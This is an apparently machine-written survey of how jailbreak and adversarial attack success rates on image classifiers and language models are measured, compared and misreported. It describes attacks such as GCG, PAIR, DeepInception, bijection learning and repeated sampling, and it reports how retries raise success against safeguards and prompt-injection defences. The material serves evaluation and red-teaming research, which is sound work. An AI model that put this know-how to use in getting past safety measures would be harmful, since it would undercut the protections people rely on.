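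The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove both the noise and any adversarial change. Robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns and 88% with fresh noise each time. Three rotating patterns matched fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic cleaning step.

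The remaining 21 points are harder to interpret. Inputs that fool the classifier under several noise patterns are rarer than those that fool it under one, so some of the benefit may be real. But an attack can also lose strength when it follows the gradient for one pattern and is then evaluated under another. Three patterns are easy for an attacker to learn, so an attack that optimises against all three at once would be worth testing.

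Fixing the noise in a deployed system also removes the Nag Factor, the attacker's gain from resending an input. An image that the random version classifies correctly on 90% of draws is then classified either always correctly or always incorrectly, depending on which noise the defender fixed. Expected accuracy on a single query stays the same. However, randomised smoothing loses its mathematical guarantee of robustness, which depends on fresh noise.

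A deterministic copy is also easier to evaluate. Its answers don't change between queries, which makes it much easier to compare PGD with a brute-force search of part of the region around an image. Lucas and colleagues made this comparison on slices of one to six dimensions, using k-Winners-Take-All, a defence known to mask gradients. Of the images that at least one search method broke, one PGD run broke 63%, ten restarts broke 86%, twenty broke 91% and a grid search broke 95%. On an undefended network, one PGD run broke 92% and ten restarts broke them all. A grid search that beats PGD with many restarts is a warning that the gradients are misleading.

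### Refusals that change from one response to the next

Language models vary in a similar way even without an attack. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request at four temperatures, with five seeds per temperature, giving 70,080 responses in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

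Larsen counts a flip when the five responses at one temperature do not all get the same label. The average flip rate across the four models was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 5.1% to 23.6%.

Many flips involve partial compliance. When responses at all four temperatures were pooled, 24.9% of prompts had at least two different labels. This fell to 11.4% when partial compliance was counted as refusal. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so flips often occur on requests where it is unclear what the model should do.

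Flips are possible even at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word, because small rounding differences on the graphics processors can change one word and then the rest of the response. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Monteuuis and colleagues found the same problem in commercial models when they sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

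Some of the flips at temperature 0 also came from the grader. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, and for 9 of those prompts the grader gave the identical texts different labels. Larsen therefore treats 9 of that model's 81 flips as the minimum number due to the grader. The true number could be much higher, since the grader would produce about 51 flips by itself if it were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts. This estimate is rough because prompts with identical responses may not be typical, but it makes the 7.8% hard to attribute to the models alone.

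A flip rate also depends on the number of responses sampled per prompt. If a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, five responses will show a flip only 23% of the time, and the prompt will otherwise look stable.

Larsen also estimated how many queries an attacker would need when repeating the same prompt. Among prompt-model pairs that produced full compliance at least once, the median expected number of queries was 2. If each response complies with probability $c$, the expected number of queries to get the first compliance is $1/c$, so a median of 2 corresponds to compliance about half the time.

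This median covers only 454 of the 3,504 combinations. The other 87% never drew full compliance in 20 responses, which is still consistent with a compliance rate of up to about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. A prompt that works 1% of the time would be missing from the 454 in four cases out of five, and in the rest its measured success rate would be at least five times the true rate. The median therefore describes requests that are already easy to get through, and is a poor guide to how long an attacker would need for a typical request.

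Larsen recommends drawing at least three responses per prompt for reliable evaluation, and more at high temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the majority label of all five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. A majority label describes only what a model usually does. If a model complies with a request 20% of the time, most of the three responses will be refusals in 90% of tests, but an attacker who can ask ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one compliant response.

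### Ten harmful verdicts in a row

Researchers disagree about whether this randomness makes published attack success rates too high or too low. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis and colleagues argue that they are too high. A paper may count a jailbreak prompt as successful because it worked once, although it often fails when someone tries it again. Their proposed measure counts a prompt only if $k$ evaluations in a row end in a harmful verdict:

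$$\text{CAS}(r,k)=\prod_{j=1}^{k} r_j.$$

Each $r_j$ is 1 for a harmful verdict and 0 for a harmless one, so a single harmless verdict makes the product 0. The success rate is the share of prompts with a product of 1.

They tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and graded the responses with two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard. One attack, Best-of-N, tries random variations of a request. The other three, including PAIR, use a second language model to write prompts. Across 11 combinations of attack, model and grader, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when success required ten harmful verdicts instead of one. For PAIR, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

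Monteuuis and colleagues attribute these falls entirely to randomness in the grader, because the falls disappeared when the grader ran at temperature 0. Under the ten-verdict rule, one attack's success rate was 32% at a grader temperature of 1 and 86% at temperature 0. The experiment shows that a noisy grader can determine the result, but it provides little evidence that the target models refused on later attempts or that the jailbreaks were unreliable.

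The claim that requiring only one verdict biases success rates upwards also depends on what the rate is meant to measure. One new verdict per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average chance of a harmful verdict. The rate is too high only if it is meant to estimate the chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row.

The success rate is inflated when an attack selects a prompt because it succeeded once and the paper then reports that same success. In these experiments, Best-of-N could try up to 10,000 variations per request and stopped at the first that passed. If every variation has a 0.1% chance of success, the attack will almost certainly find a prompt that succeeds once but fails 99.9% of the time when tried again. Randomised image defences have the same selection problem, and testing the selected prompt on fresh responses solves it just as fresh noise does for those defences.

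Monteuuis and colleagues also built their consistency requirement into the attacks. When an attack had to get ten harmful verdicts in a row before accepting a prompt, the share of prompts that later passed the ten-verdict test rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. Two papers can therefore report Best-of-N results that differ by 30 points because they used different acceptance rules.

The attacks ranked in the same order in these tests, with PAIR first and Best-of-N last, whether success required one verdict or ten. Some comparisons were small, however. The comparison of attack seeds used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved the success rate by ten percentage points.

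### Fifty responses instead of one

In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) conclude the opposite, that standard evaluations understate the danger. Many attacks use nearly all their computation to improve a prompt and then draw a single response at temperature 0. A deployed model produces huge numbers of responses, so even a small chance of a harmful one matters.

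The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. They saved the prompt from every step of each attack and sampled many responses to each prompt at temperature 0.7. A grader then scored each response from 0 (harmless) to 1 (maximally harmful), and a request counted as a success if any of its responses scored above 0.5. The table shows success rates (%) for GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for text to add to the request.

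| Model | One response | At least one of 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 65 |
| Llama 2 7B with extra refusal training | 6 | 37 |
| Llama 3 8B with the Circuit Breakers defence | 3 | 12 |

An attack inevitably succeeds more often with 50 chances than with one, so Beyer and colleagues also compared attacks with total computation held fixed, counting both the search for a prompt and the responses. Success rates still rose by up to 37 percentage points. In some cases, attacks with more sampling matched the original success rate with about a hundredth of the computation.

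Sampling helps so much because it takes little computation. One step of GCG takes as much computation as 92 responses of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and for the other attacks the ratio ranged from 35 to 392. An attacker who skips one step can therefore sample dozens of extra responses with the same computation. These ratios exclude the effort of recognising which response is harmful, but that should usually be small by comparison.

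The standard method understates the risk from repeated attempts because it draws only one response, not because it uses temperature 0. Across all experiments, the success rate was 16.4% for one response at temperature 0 and 14.1% for one randomly sampled response, a difference that could be due to chance.

Repeated sampling can also make an attack seem more effective than it is. On Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, unmodified requests succeeded 12% of the time with one response, and 71% of them succeeded at least once in 1,000 responses. An attack that draws a new response after every change to its prompt gets some of this benefit whether or not the changes help. When Beyer and colleagues compared prompts from successive steps, using the same number of responses for each, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts than they had started with. A fair test of an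 attack should therefore include the unmodified request with the same number of responses, much as a fair test of a randomised image defence includes the unaltered image.

Sampling more responses can also change which model looks safer. Against GCG, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one response and less safe with 50. The gaps were only 7 and 8 requests out of 100, so the reversal could be due to chance. A related attack gives stronger evidence that the number of responses matters. It succeeded on 37% of requests for both models with one response, but with 50 responses it succeeded on 84% for Gemma and 68% for Llama.

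All these success rates are probably too high, because people who checked a sample of the responses the grader had labelled harmful agreed with only a little over half of the labels. Beyer and colleagues corrected for this and still found a large gain from sampling, since most successful requests had several harmful responses among the 50.

### One prompt, two questions

The two positions are compatible because they concern different events. If a prompt succeeds 30% of the time and responses are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, while the chance of at least one success in five attempts is $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. The same prompt can therefore look nearly useless or dangerous, depending on the measure. The table gives the same calculation for other prompts.

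| Chance of success per response | At least one success in five | Five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | less than 0.001% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.24% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 90% | more than 99.9% | 59% |

Monteuuis and colleagues draw this distinction in an appendix, where they describe "at least one" as the right rule for an attacker satisfied with any success. Over a set of requests, their measure is the average of $p^k$, which approaches the share of requests on which the attack never fails as $k$ grows. Under the "at least one" rule, the average is of $1-(1-p)^k$ instead, and it approaches the share on which the attack ever succeeds.

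Suppose $p$ varies across requests according to the Beta distribution used above for restarts, with $a=0.3$ and $b=1$. The average of $p^k$ is then $a/(a+k)$. One attempt per request gives a success rate of 23%. With ten attempts, 56% of requests succeed at least once and only 2.9% succeed every time.

The choice of measure can also decide which of two attacks looks stronger. Suppose one attack has a 30% chance of success on every request, while another always succeeds on a quarter of the requests and never on the rest. The first attack's success rate is 30% with a single attempt per request, 0.24% if five out of five attempts must succeed, and 83% if at least one of five must succeed. The second attack's rate is 25% under all three measures. Model developers might worry more about the first attack, because it eventually succeeds on every request.

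The right measure depends on the threat. Beyer and colleagues' approach fits a user who can keep asking. If 1,000 people copy a prompt from a website and each try it once, the average success rate gives the expected number of harmful responses, which is 300 for a prompt that works 30% of the time. The chance of several successes in a row matters when one failure ends the attempt, as when an attack on an automated system has to get through five steps and any refusal raises an alarm. If the attacker can retry each step, getting through all five takes about 17 attempts on average at a 30% success rate per step, so the low chance of five successes in a row doesn't protect the system.

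An evaluator can avoid choosing in advance by drawing $n$ new responses to each final prompt and recording the number of successes, $c$. The ratio $c/n$ estimates the success rate for one attempt, and the formula for recorded restarts gives the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. The corresponding unbiased estimate for $k$ successes in a row is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

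With 6 successes in 20 responses, the estimates for five attempts are 87% for at least one success and 0.04% for five successes in a row. The true values for a prompt with $p=0.3$ are 83% and 0.24%, so 20 responses are too few to measure consistency well on a single prompt. The errors tend to cancel when the evaluator averages over many prompts. Readers can then calculate the measure that fits the attacker they are considering.

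## Can attack success rates on language models be compared across studies?

Two studies can report different success rates for the same attack because they used different models, requests, graders or budgets. The difference can also be due to chance. Before comparing two attacks, it helps to know how much a single attack's success rate varies from run to run.

### The same attack with three seeds

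Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a genetic search, an attack that keeps a population of candidate prompts and repeatedly recombines the best ones. They ran it with three seeds on the same 100 harmful requests against the open model Vicuna-7B, without safeguards. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests over the three runs.

To find out whether the runs broke the *same* requests, they used the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros. If each run succeeds on a share $p$ of the requests, and a share $s$ succeeds in both runs, then

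$$\phi=\frac{s-p^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

The coefficient $\phi$ is 0 if two runs are unrelated and both succeed on a share $p^2$ of requests by chance, and 1 if they break exactly the same requests. For the three pairs of runs it was 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, which average 0.62.

With $p=0.74$, a coefficient of 0.62 means that two runs both break about 67 of the 100 requests and both fail on about 19. Each run also breaks about 7 requests that the other doesn't, so about 15 outcomes change when only the seed changes. (Unrelated runs would disagree on 38.)

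Most of these changes cancel out in the success rate. If each of the 15 is equally likely to go in either direction, the difference between the two runs' success rates has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If a new attack beats an old one by 5 points with one run of each, the difference could easily be luck. A researcher who ran the search twice and counted a request as broken if either run succeeded would report about 81% instead of 74%.

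The grader could have caused some of the disagreement. Alotaibi and Ahmed checked this by having the same language model grade one set of saved responses many times. They split the verdicts into two groups, took the majority in each and compared the results. The average coefficient was 0.926, which at a 74% success rate corresponds to about 3 changed outcomes in 100. Most of the 15 changes must therefore have come from the attack and the model rather than the grader.

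They attribute most of the gap to the randomness of the search. Some of it comes from the model's own computation, because 6.3% of responses changed when they sent identical prompts again at temperature 0. The 0.926 is also based on majority votes. Single verdicts on whether an attack succeeded changed on 4.7% of repeated calls to the grader, so a study that grades each response once will have a noisier result.

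A grader's verdicts can be consistent but wrong. When a second grader from another developer labelled 120 responses from each run, the two graders agreed on 78% to 87% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.33 to 0.59. One of the researchers labelled 80 responses to which the first grader had given the same verdict every time. The researcher did not see those verdicts beforehand and disagreed with 17 of them.

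The first grader also refused to grade 240 of about 8,000 responses, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting these refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards tested.

Agreement between seeds was weaker on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily. The attack succeeded about 15% of the time, and the average coefficient was 0.30. Two runs that each succeeded on about 15 requests had only about 6 in common. The three pairs of runs had coefficients of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, so agreement between seeds is hard to measure from a single pair. The coefficient also averaged about 0.30 on Vicuna for a second attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts.

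These numbers matter for any claim that two defences share a weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and compared which requests got past each one. Excluding a guard model that blocked almost everything, the coefficients for pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This overlap is not enough to show a shared blind spot, because repeated runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a coefficient of 0.62. Some requests get through more easily than others, so any two lists of successes will overlap.

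### Rankings that reverse

A difference in success rates that is too large to be chance can still come from the rules of the test. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). On Vicuna, they compared DeepInception, which puts the request inside a fictional story, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request.

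In the first comparison, DeepInception got one response per request, while the rewriting attack ran five separate searches with up to five rewrites each. In the second, DeepInception got five responses per request, and the rewriting attack ran one search with up to five rewrites.

| Attack | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% | 66% |
| Rewriting | 64% | 16% |

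The rewriting attack went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. Nguyen and colleagues changed both the number of responses and how the rewriting attack arranged them, so they don't claim that the number alone caused the reversal. But simple arithmetic suggests that the lost searches could account for most of the drop in the rewriting attack's success rate. If one search succeeds on 16% of requests, five independent searches succeed on at most $1-0.84^5$, or 58%, which is close to the 64% measured on only 50 requests.

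They did not repeat the runs, so the exact size of the reversal is uncertain. Limiting each attack to five responses also does not make the second comparison completely fair, because the rewriting attack calls a model to produce and check its rewrites as well. Plotting each attack's success against its budget would be more useful than either comparison.

The ranking of two attacks can also depend on the defence. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the genetic search beat the attack that rewrites its own prompts by 74% to 22% on the undefended model. When the guard model, a separate network that classifies prompts and responses, was added, the genetic search succeeded only 3% of the time and the other attack 19%. The genetic search had about thirty times the budget in both cases, so budget can't explain why it did worse against the guard model. A study that used only the genetic search would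 have made the guard model look nearly perfect.

Changing the grader had an even larger effect in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. The first grader, keyword matching, counted a response as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second, a small classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses, gave each response a risk score. The third used a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, to judge whether the response refused and whether it was specific and convincing. The table shows average success rates over the three models for four of the attacks.

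| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack ranked first of eight under the first two graders and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses that a scoring model had selected and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such responses give no harmful help, even though they contain no refusal phrase.

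The Qwen3-30B column can't be taken as the truth, because Nguyen and colleagues had not validated that grader for this task, and the persuasion attack, which ranked first under it, used the same model to write its prompts. The graders also differ in more than strictness. The classifier scored DeepInception much lower than Qwen3-30B did but scored translation much higher, so no single correction factor can convert one grader's success rates into another's.

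### How a grader's mistakes accumulate

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times without a jailbreak. In the main benchmark, with one response per request, these unchanged requests had a success rate of 0% under all three graders. With 100 responses per request, the rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers checked the responses informally and estimated the true rate at about 42%.

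Repeated sampling therefore seems to have uncovered real failures, as it did in the experiments by Beyer and colleagues. But it also gave each grader 100 chances per request to make a mistake. Suppose that all $K$ responses to a request are harmless and the grader wrongly flags each one with probability $f$, independently of the others. As with restarts, the chance of at least one false success is one minus the chance of none:

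$$1-(1-f)^K.$$

The table gives this chance for three error rates.

| Error rate per response | 1 response | 10 responses | 50 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

A grader with a 1% error rate would be excellent for most purposes, but with 100 responses per request, it would report a success on about 63% of the requests that never produced one. If 42% of requests really succeeded, the reported rate would be $42\%+58\%\times 0.634$, or about 79%, which is almost exactly what the classifier reported. This doesn't prove that the classifier's error rate was 1%, but it shows that a small error rate would be enough to explain the gap.

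The opposite mistake, missing a harmful response, is less likely to change the result when a request produces several harmful responses, because the grader has to miss all of them. If there are five and the grader misses each with probability 30%, it misses all five only 0.2% of the time. A success rate that counts the best of many responses therefore tends to be too high even when the grader makes both kinds of mistake equally often.

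The formula overstates the problem if errors cluster on a few requests. Suppose the grader wrongly counts 10% of responses as successes on one request in ten and makes no errors on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1%, but after 100 responses per request it reports false successes on only about 10% of requests. An evaluator therefore needs to know how errors are distributed across requests as well as their average rate.

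One inexpensive safeguard is to send the response that counted as a success to a second, independent grader. If that grader also has a 1% error rate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first grader's, the chance of a false success over 100 responses falls from 63% to about 0.6%. Real graders probably share some mistakes, such as accepting confident nonsense as a success, so the improvement would be smaller. Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking graders against human labels under the same selection procedure as the final evaluation, because accuracy on randomly chosen responses is a poor guide to accuracy on the highest-scoring response of 100.

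### When two success rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison valid. Conceptual coherence requires the two studies to estimate quantities that make sense to compare. Measurement validity requires each reported rate to be a good estimate of its quantity. They compare a breach of conceptual coherence to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for the old one, a flaw that a larger sample would not fix.

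To apply the conditions, a study has to specify what counts as success, which population of requests it is interested in and what the attacker may do. Many papers leave some of this out. Chouldechova and colleagues list three further ways in which success rates with the same name can differ:

- Some papers tune an attack on the same requests they use to test it, and others test it on new requests.
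- Some use one jailbreak for every request, and others look for a separate one each time.
- Some count a request after one attempt, and others count it if any of many attempts succeeds.

Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for a new method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for the older attack GCG. The new method sampled 392 responses to each request across 49 settings and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. GCG sampled only one response, to its final prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude only that the two methods cannot be ranked from these numbers. They suggest a fairer test in which GCG also gets 392 attempts, using prompts from different steps of its search.

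They then tested whether the sampling settings made Llama 2 more vulnerable, as the 2023 paper had concluded. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. Both can happen because a higher temperature spreads the same average chance of success over more requests, so extra attempts succeed on more of them.

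Repeated sampling is therefore a strong baseline that an elaborate attack ought to beat. A 2024 comparison by Junjie Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request, and the best method had a success rate of 88% on Llama 2 7B. The unmodified requests got only one attempt and had a success rate of 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 attempts at a high temperature, the success rate was 83%, while many of the 17 methods had scored below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the 5-point gap between the unmodified requests and the best method means little. But much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts.

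That comparison also included requests that a model can answer without doing any harm, such as how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly break the relevant usage policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe, and including them makes comparisons between categories of harm unreliable.

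Using the same grader in both studies doesn't guarantee validity either. If a share $\alpha$ of attacks truly succeeds, and the grader recognises a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, the expected success rate is

$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose that attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models, and the same grader scores both. On the first model, the grader correctly flags 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so it reports a success rate of 46%. On the second, it correctly flags 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so it reports 60%. The grader classifies 80% of responses correctly on each model, yet the second model looks less safe. An evaluator can only detect this distortion by measuring both kinds of error separately for each model.

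Something similar may have happened in a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, which Chouldechova and colleagues cite. Under a rule-based grader, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a language-model grader, the figures were 64% and 36%, so which model appeared safer depended on the grader.

### The best variant, the average and the union

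Even with a fixed model, grader and set of requests, an attack has settings that its user must choose. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers should report how success varies over these settings, and they propose two measures. Variant sensitivity is the gap between the best variant and the average one, as a share of the best:

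$$\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

It is 0 if all variants do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of requests for which at least one variant succeeds.

Maple and colleagues tested both on PAIR. They used three instruction templates for the language model that writes its prompts and allowed one, two or three rounds of revision. These are the success rates on 100 requests to Mistral-7B:

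| Template | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Appeal to authority | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

The best of the nine variants succeeded on 69% of requests and the average was 39.7%, so the sensitivity is $(69-39.7)/69$, or 0.425. At least one variant succeeded on 88% of requests (the union coverage). A paper that reported only the 69% would overstate how well a typical variant works and understate how many requests are vulnerable to someone who tries several.

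The sensitivity depends heavily on which variants go into the average. One round of PAIR is the same attack as three rounds, but with a smaller budget, so averaging over rounds mixes the effect of the template with the effect of the budget. With three rounds only, the mean is 59% and the sensitivity falls to 0.145. An author could also raise or lower the sensitivity by including or omitting poor settings. It is therefore most informative next to the full table of results, and sensitivities from two papers can be compared only if they cover the same variants.

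Union coverage has a different weakness, because trying three templates also gives the attack three attempts. If success with one template were unrelated to success with the others, the unions would be 49%, 79% and 93%, only slightly above the measured values. The templates may work on different requests, as Maple and colleagues conclude. But if the outcome of a single run is largely luck, running the best template three times might succeed on about as many requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results imply that a second run of an unchanged attack can add about 7 points. A fair test would compare the union of three templates with the union of three runs of one template with different seeds. False positives also accumulate over variants, as they do over responses.

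Maple and colleagues' second case study shows why someone else's best setting can be a poor baseline. The attack, bijection learning, uses examples to teach a model a letter code, then sends the request in that code. Maple and colleagues tested 36 combinations of how many letters the code leaves unchanged and how many examples the model sees. On Mistral-7B, the best combination succeeded on 81% of requests, the average across combinations was 16%, and every request succeeded with at least one combination. On Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral's best combination succeeded on only 1% of requests and the best one on 17%, so a researcher who copied the Mistral setting would have greatly underestimated the attack.

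The combination with the 81% success rate leaves all 26 letters unchanged by Maple and colleagues' definition, so the request is effectively in plain text. Much of that rate may reflect how often Mistral answers plain requests. Without the success rate for unmodified requests, readers cannot tell how much the attack contributed.

One objection to reporting averages is that security depends on the best attack. Real attackers don't pick settings at random, and a model is no safer because someone also tried 35 poor variants. Maple and colleagues accept that the best result is meaningful but reply that it misses requests that only other variants can break. This is a good argument for reporting union coverage, because an attacker who can choose the best variant can usually try several and succeed on any request that at least one of them breaks. It is a weaker argument for reporting the average,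 which describes no realistic attacker but can help a researcher judge whether a published figure depended on careful tuning.

If a researcher picks the best variant using the same requests that produce the final score, luck inflates the result. For example, if 36 variants all have a true success rate of 50% and their results on 100 requests vary independently, the best will score about 61% on average. Testing the chosen variant on new requests or with new seeds removes this inflation, and the objection then applies in full to the corrected figure.

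All of these comparisons also assume that the attempts differed from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that in one part of its first experiment, the hundred attempts turned out to be a single input repeated to a model with its randomness switched off. Counting distinct responses reveals this fault.

### What developers report

Developers usually publish safety results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Reporting success rates for both one attempt and many would let readers see how quickly the rate rises with repeated attempts. Anthropic has published such figures for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. According to VentureBeat, other developers had not published comparable figures as of March 2026.

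The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on the model, released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been 38% for ten and over 99% for a hundred. The measured rates rose more slowly because some cases were much harder to break than others, as with image classifiers under many restarts. The single-attempt rate would have been a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker, and extrapolating from it by assuming independence would have exaggerated that risk.

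The card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, also separates results by the kind of system. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded.

The 4.7% figure for Opus 4.5 and the 17.8% figure for Opus 4.6 come from different tests, so the increase doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was less secure. The coding results are also hard to compare. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an attack tool that adapts to its target succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. A stronger attacker or a less restricted environment could explain the change from no successes in 200 attempts to 7% on the first attempt, without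 any decline in security.

The July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 allow a better comparison because the models were tested on the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. The Decoder reports that in a general test by Gray Swan, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, scored 2.6% and 2.8%. Opus 5's rate is less than half that of Opus 4.8, but the three newest models differ by less than one percentage point, and those differences could easily depend on the seed or the grader.

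A benchmark can change between system cards even if its name stays the same. According to the reference page *Gray Swan*, Gray Swan and Anthropic found grading errors while testing Claude Mythos Preview on a benchmark that Gray Swan maintains with the UK AI Security Institute, and the published results use the corrected grading. Comparing those results with older ones from the same benchmark would require regrading the old responses.

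## Does a model trained from different random weights have the same vulnerabilities?

A training seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the data, and the random crops and flips that most training programs apply to images. Changing the seed leads to different final weights but usually almost the same accuracy. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, explain why two such networks can still differ under attack. The training images determine the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, only near those images. Where data are sparse, the gradients that update the weights are weak, so the boundary stays roughly where the initial weights put it.

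Training a network from a new seed could change its robust accuracy, which images an attacker can make it misclassify, or both. As with repeated jailbreak attacks, changes on individual images can cancel out in the overall score, so a similar score across seeds is weak evidence that the same images are vulnerable.

### Ten classifiers that differ only in their seed

Le and Cao trained ten digit classifiers that show how much the robustness score can change when it is based on proofs instead of attacks. They stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4%, then ran a leading verifier on the first 100 test images, allowing five minutes per proof. Certified robustness is the share of those images that the verifier could prove robust. They repeated the experiment on NASA photographs of Mars, with networks that classify whether a picture shows frost.

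Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 points on the Mars pictures. The table shows the results for certified robustness. Its last column gives the correlation, across the ten networks, between the number of proofs on the first 50 images and the number on the other 50.

| Dataset | Perturbation size | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation over seeds | Correlation between halves |
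|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.42 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 0.46 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 0.58 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

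Le and Cao compared these figures with 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which, by their count, reported confidence intervals. The largest gains in those papers ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all smaller than both 28.9 points and the 11.8 points for Mars. A standard deviation measured from only ten seeds is uncertain, so they tested whether the true value exceeds the two largest gains. The evidence that it does was overwhelming for MNIST. For Mars, the standard deviation was significantly larger than 8.5 points ($p=0.046$) but not significantly larger than 9.85 points ($p=0.17$).

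One study used the two halves of the test set to check whether a seed's luck on one half carried over to the other. On MNIST, the networks with many proofs on one half also had many on the other. The correlation was as low as 0.31 on the Mars pictures, and the study's warning that a seed's luck may not last is based on that result.

### What produced the spread

The MNIST networks did differ, but by less than a standard deviation of 28.9 points suggests. Average certified robustness fell from 81.6% to 22.3% as the perturbation size rose from 0.006 to 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. At that rate, a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in the networks' tolerance for perturbations, or 14% of 0.007. If certified robustness falls more steeply for single networks than for their average, the difference is even smaller. The spread would be close to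 zero at a perturbation size where every network has proofs for nearly all images, or for almost none.

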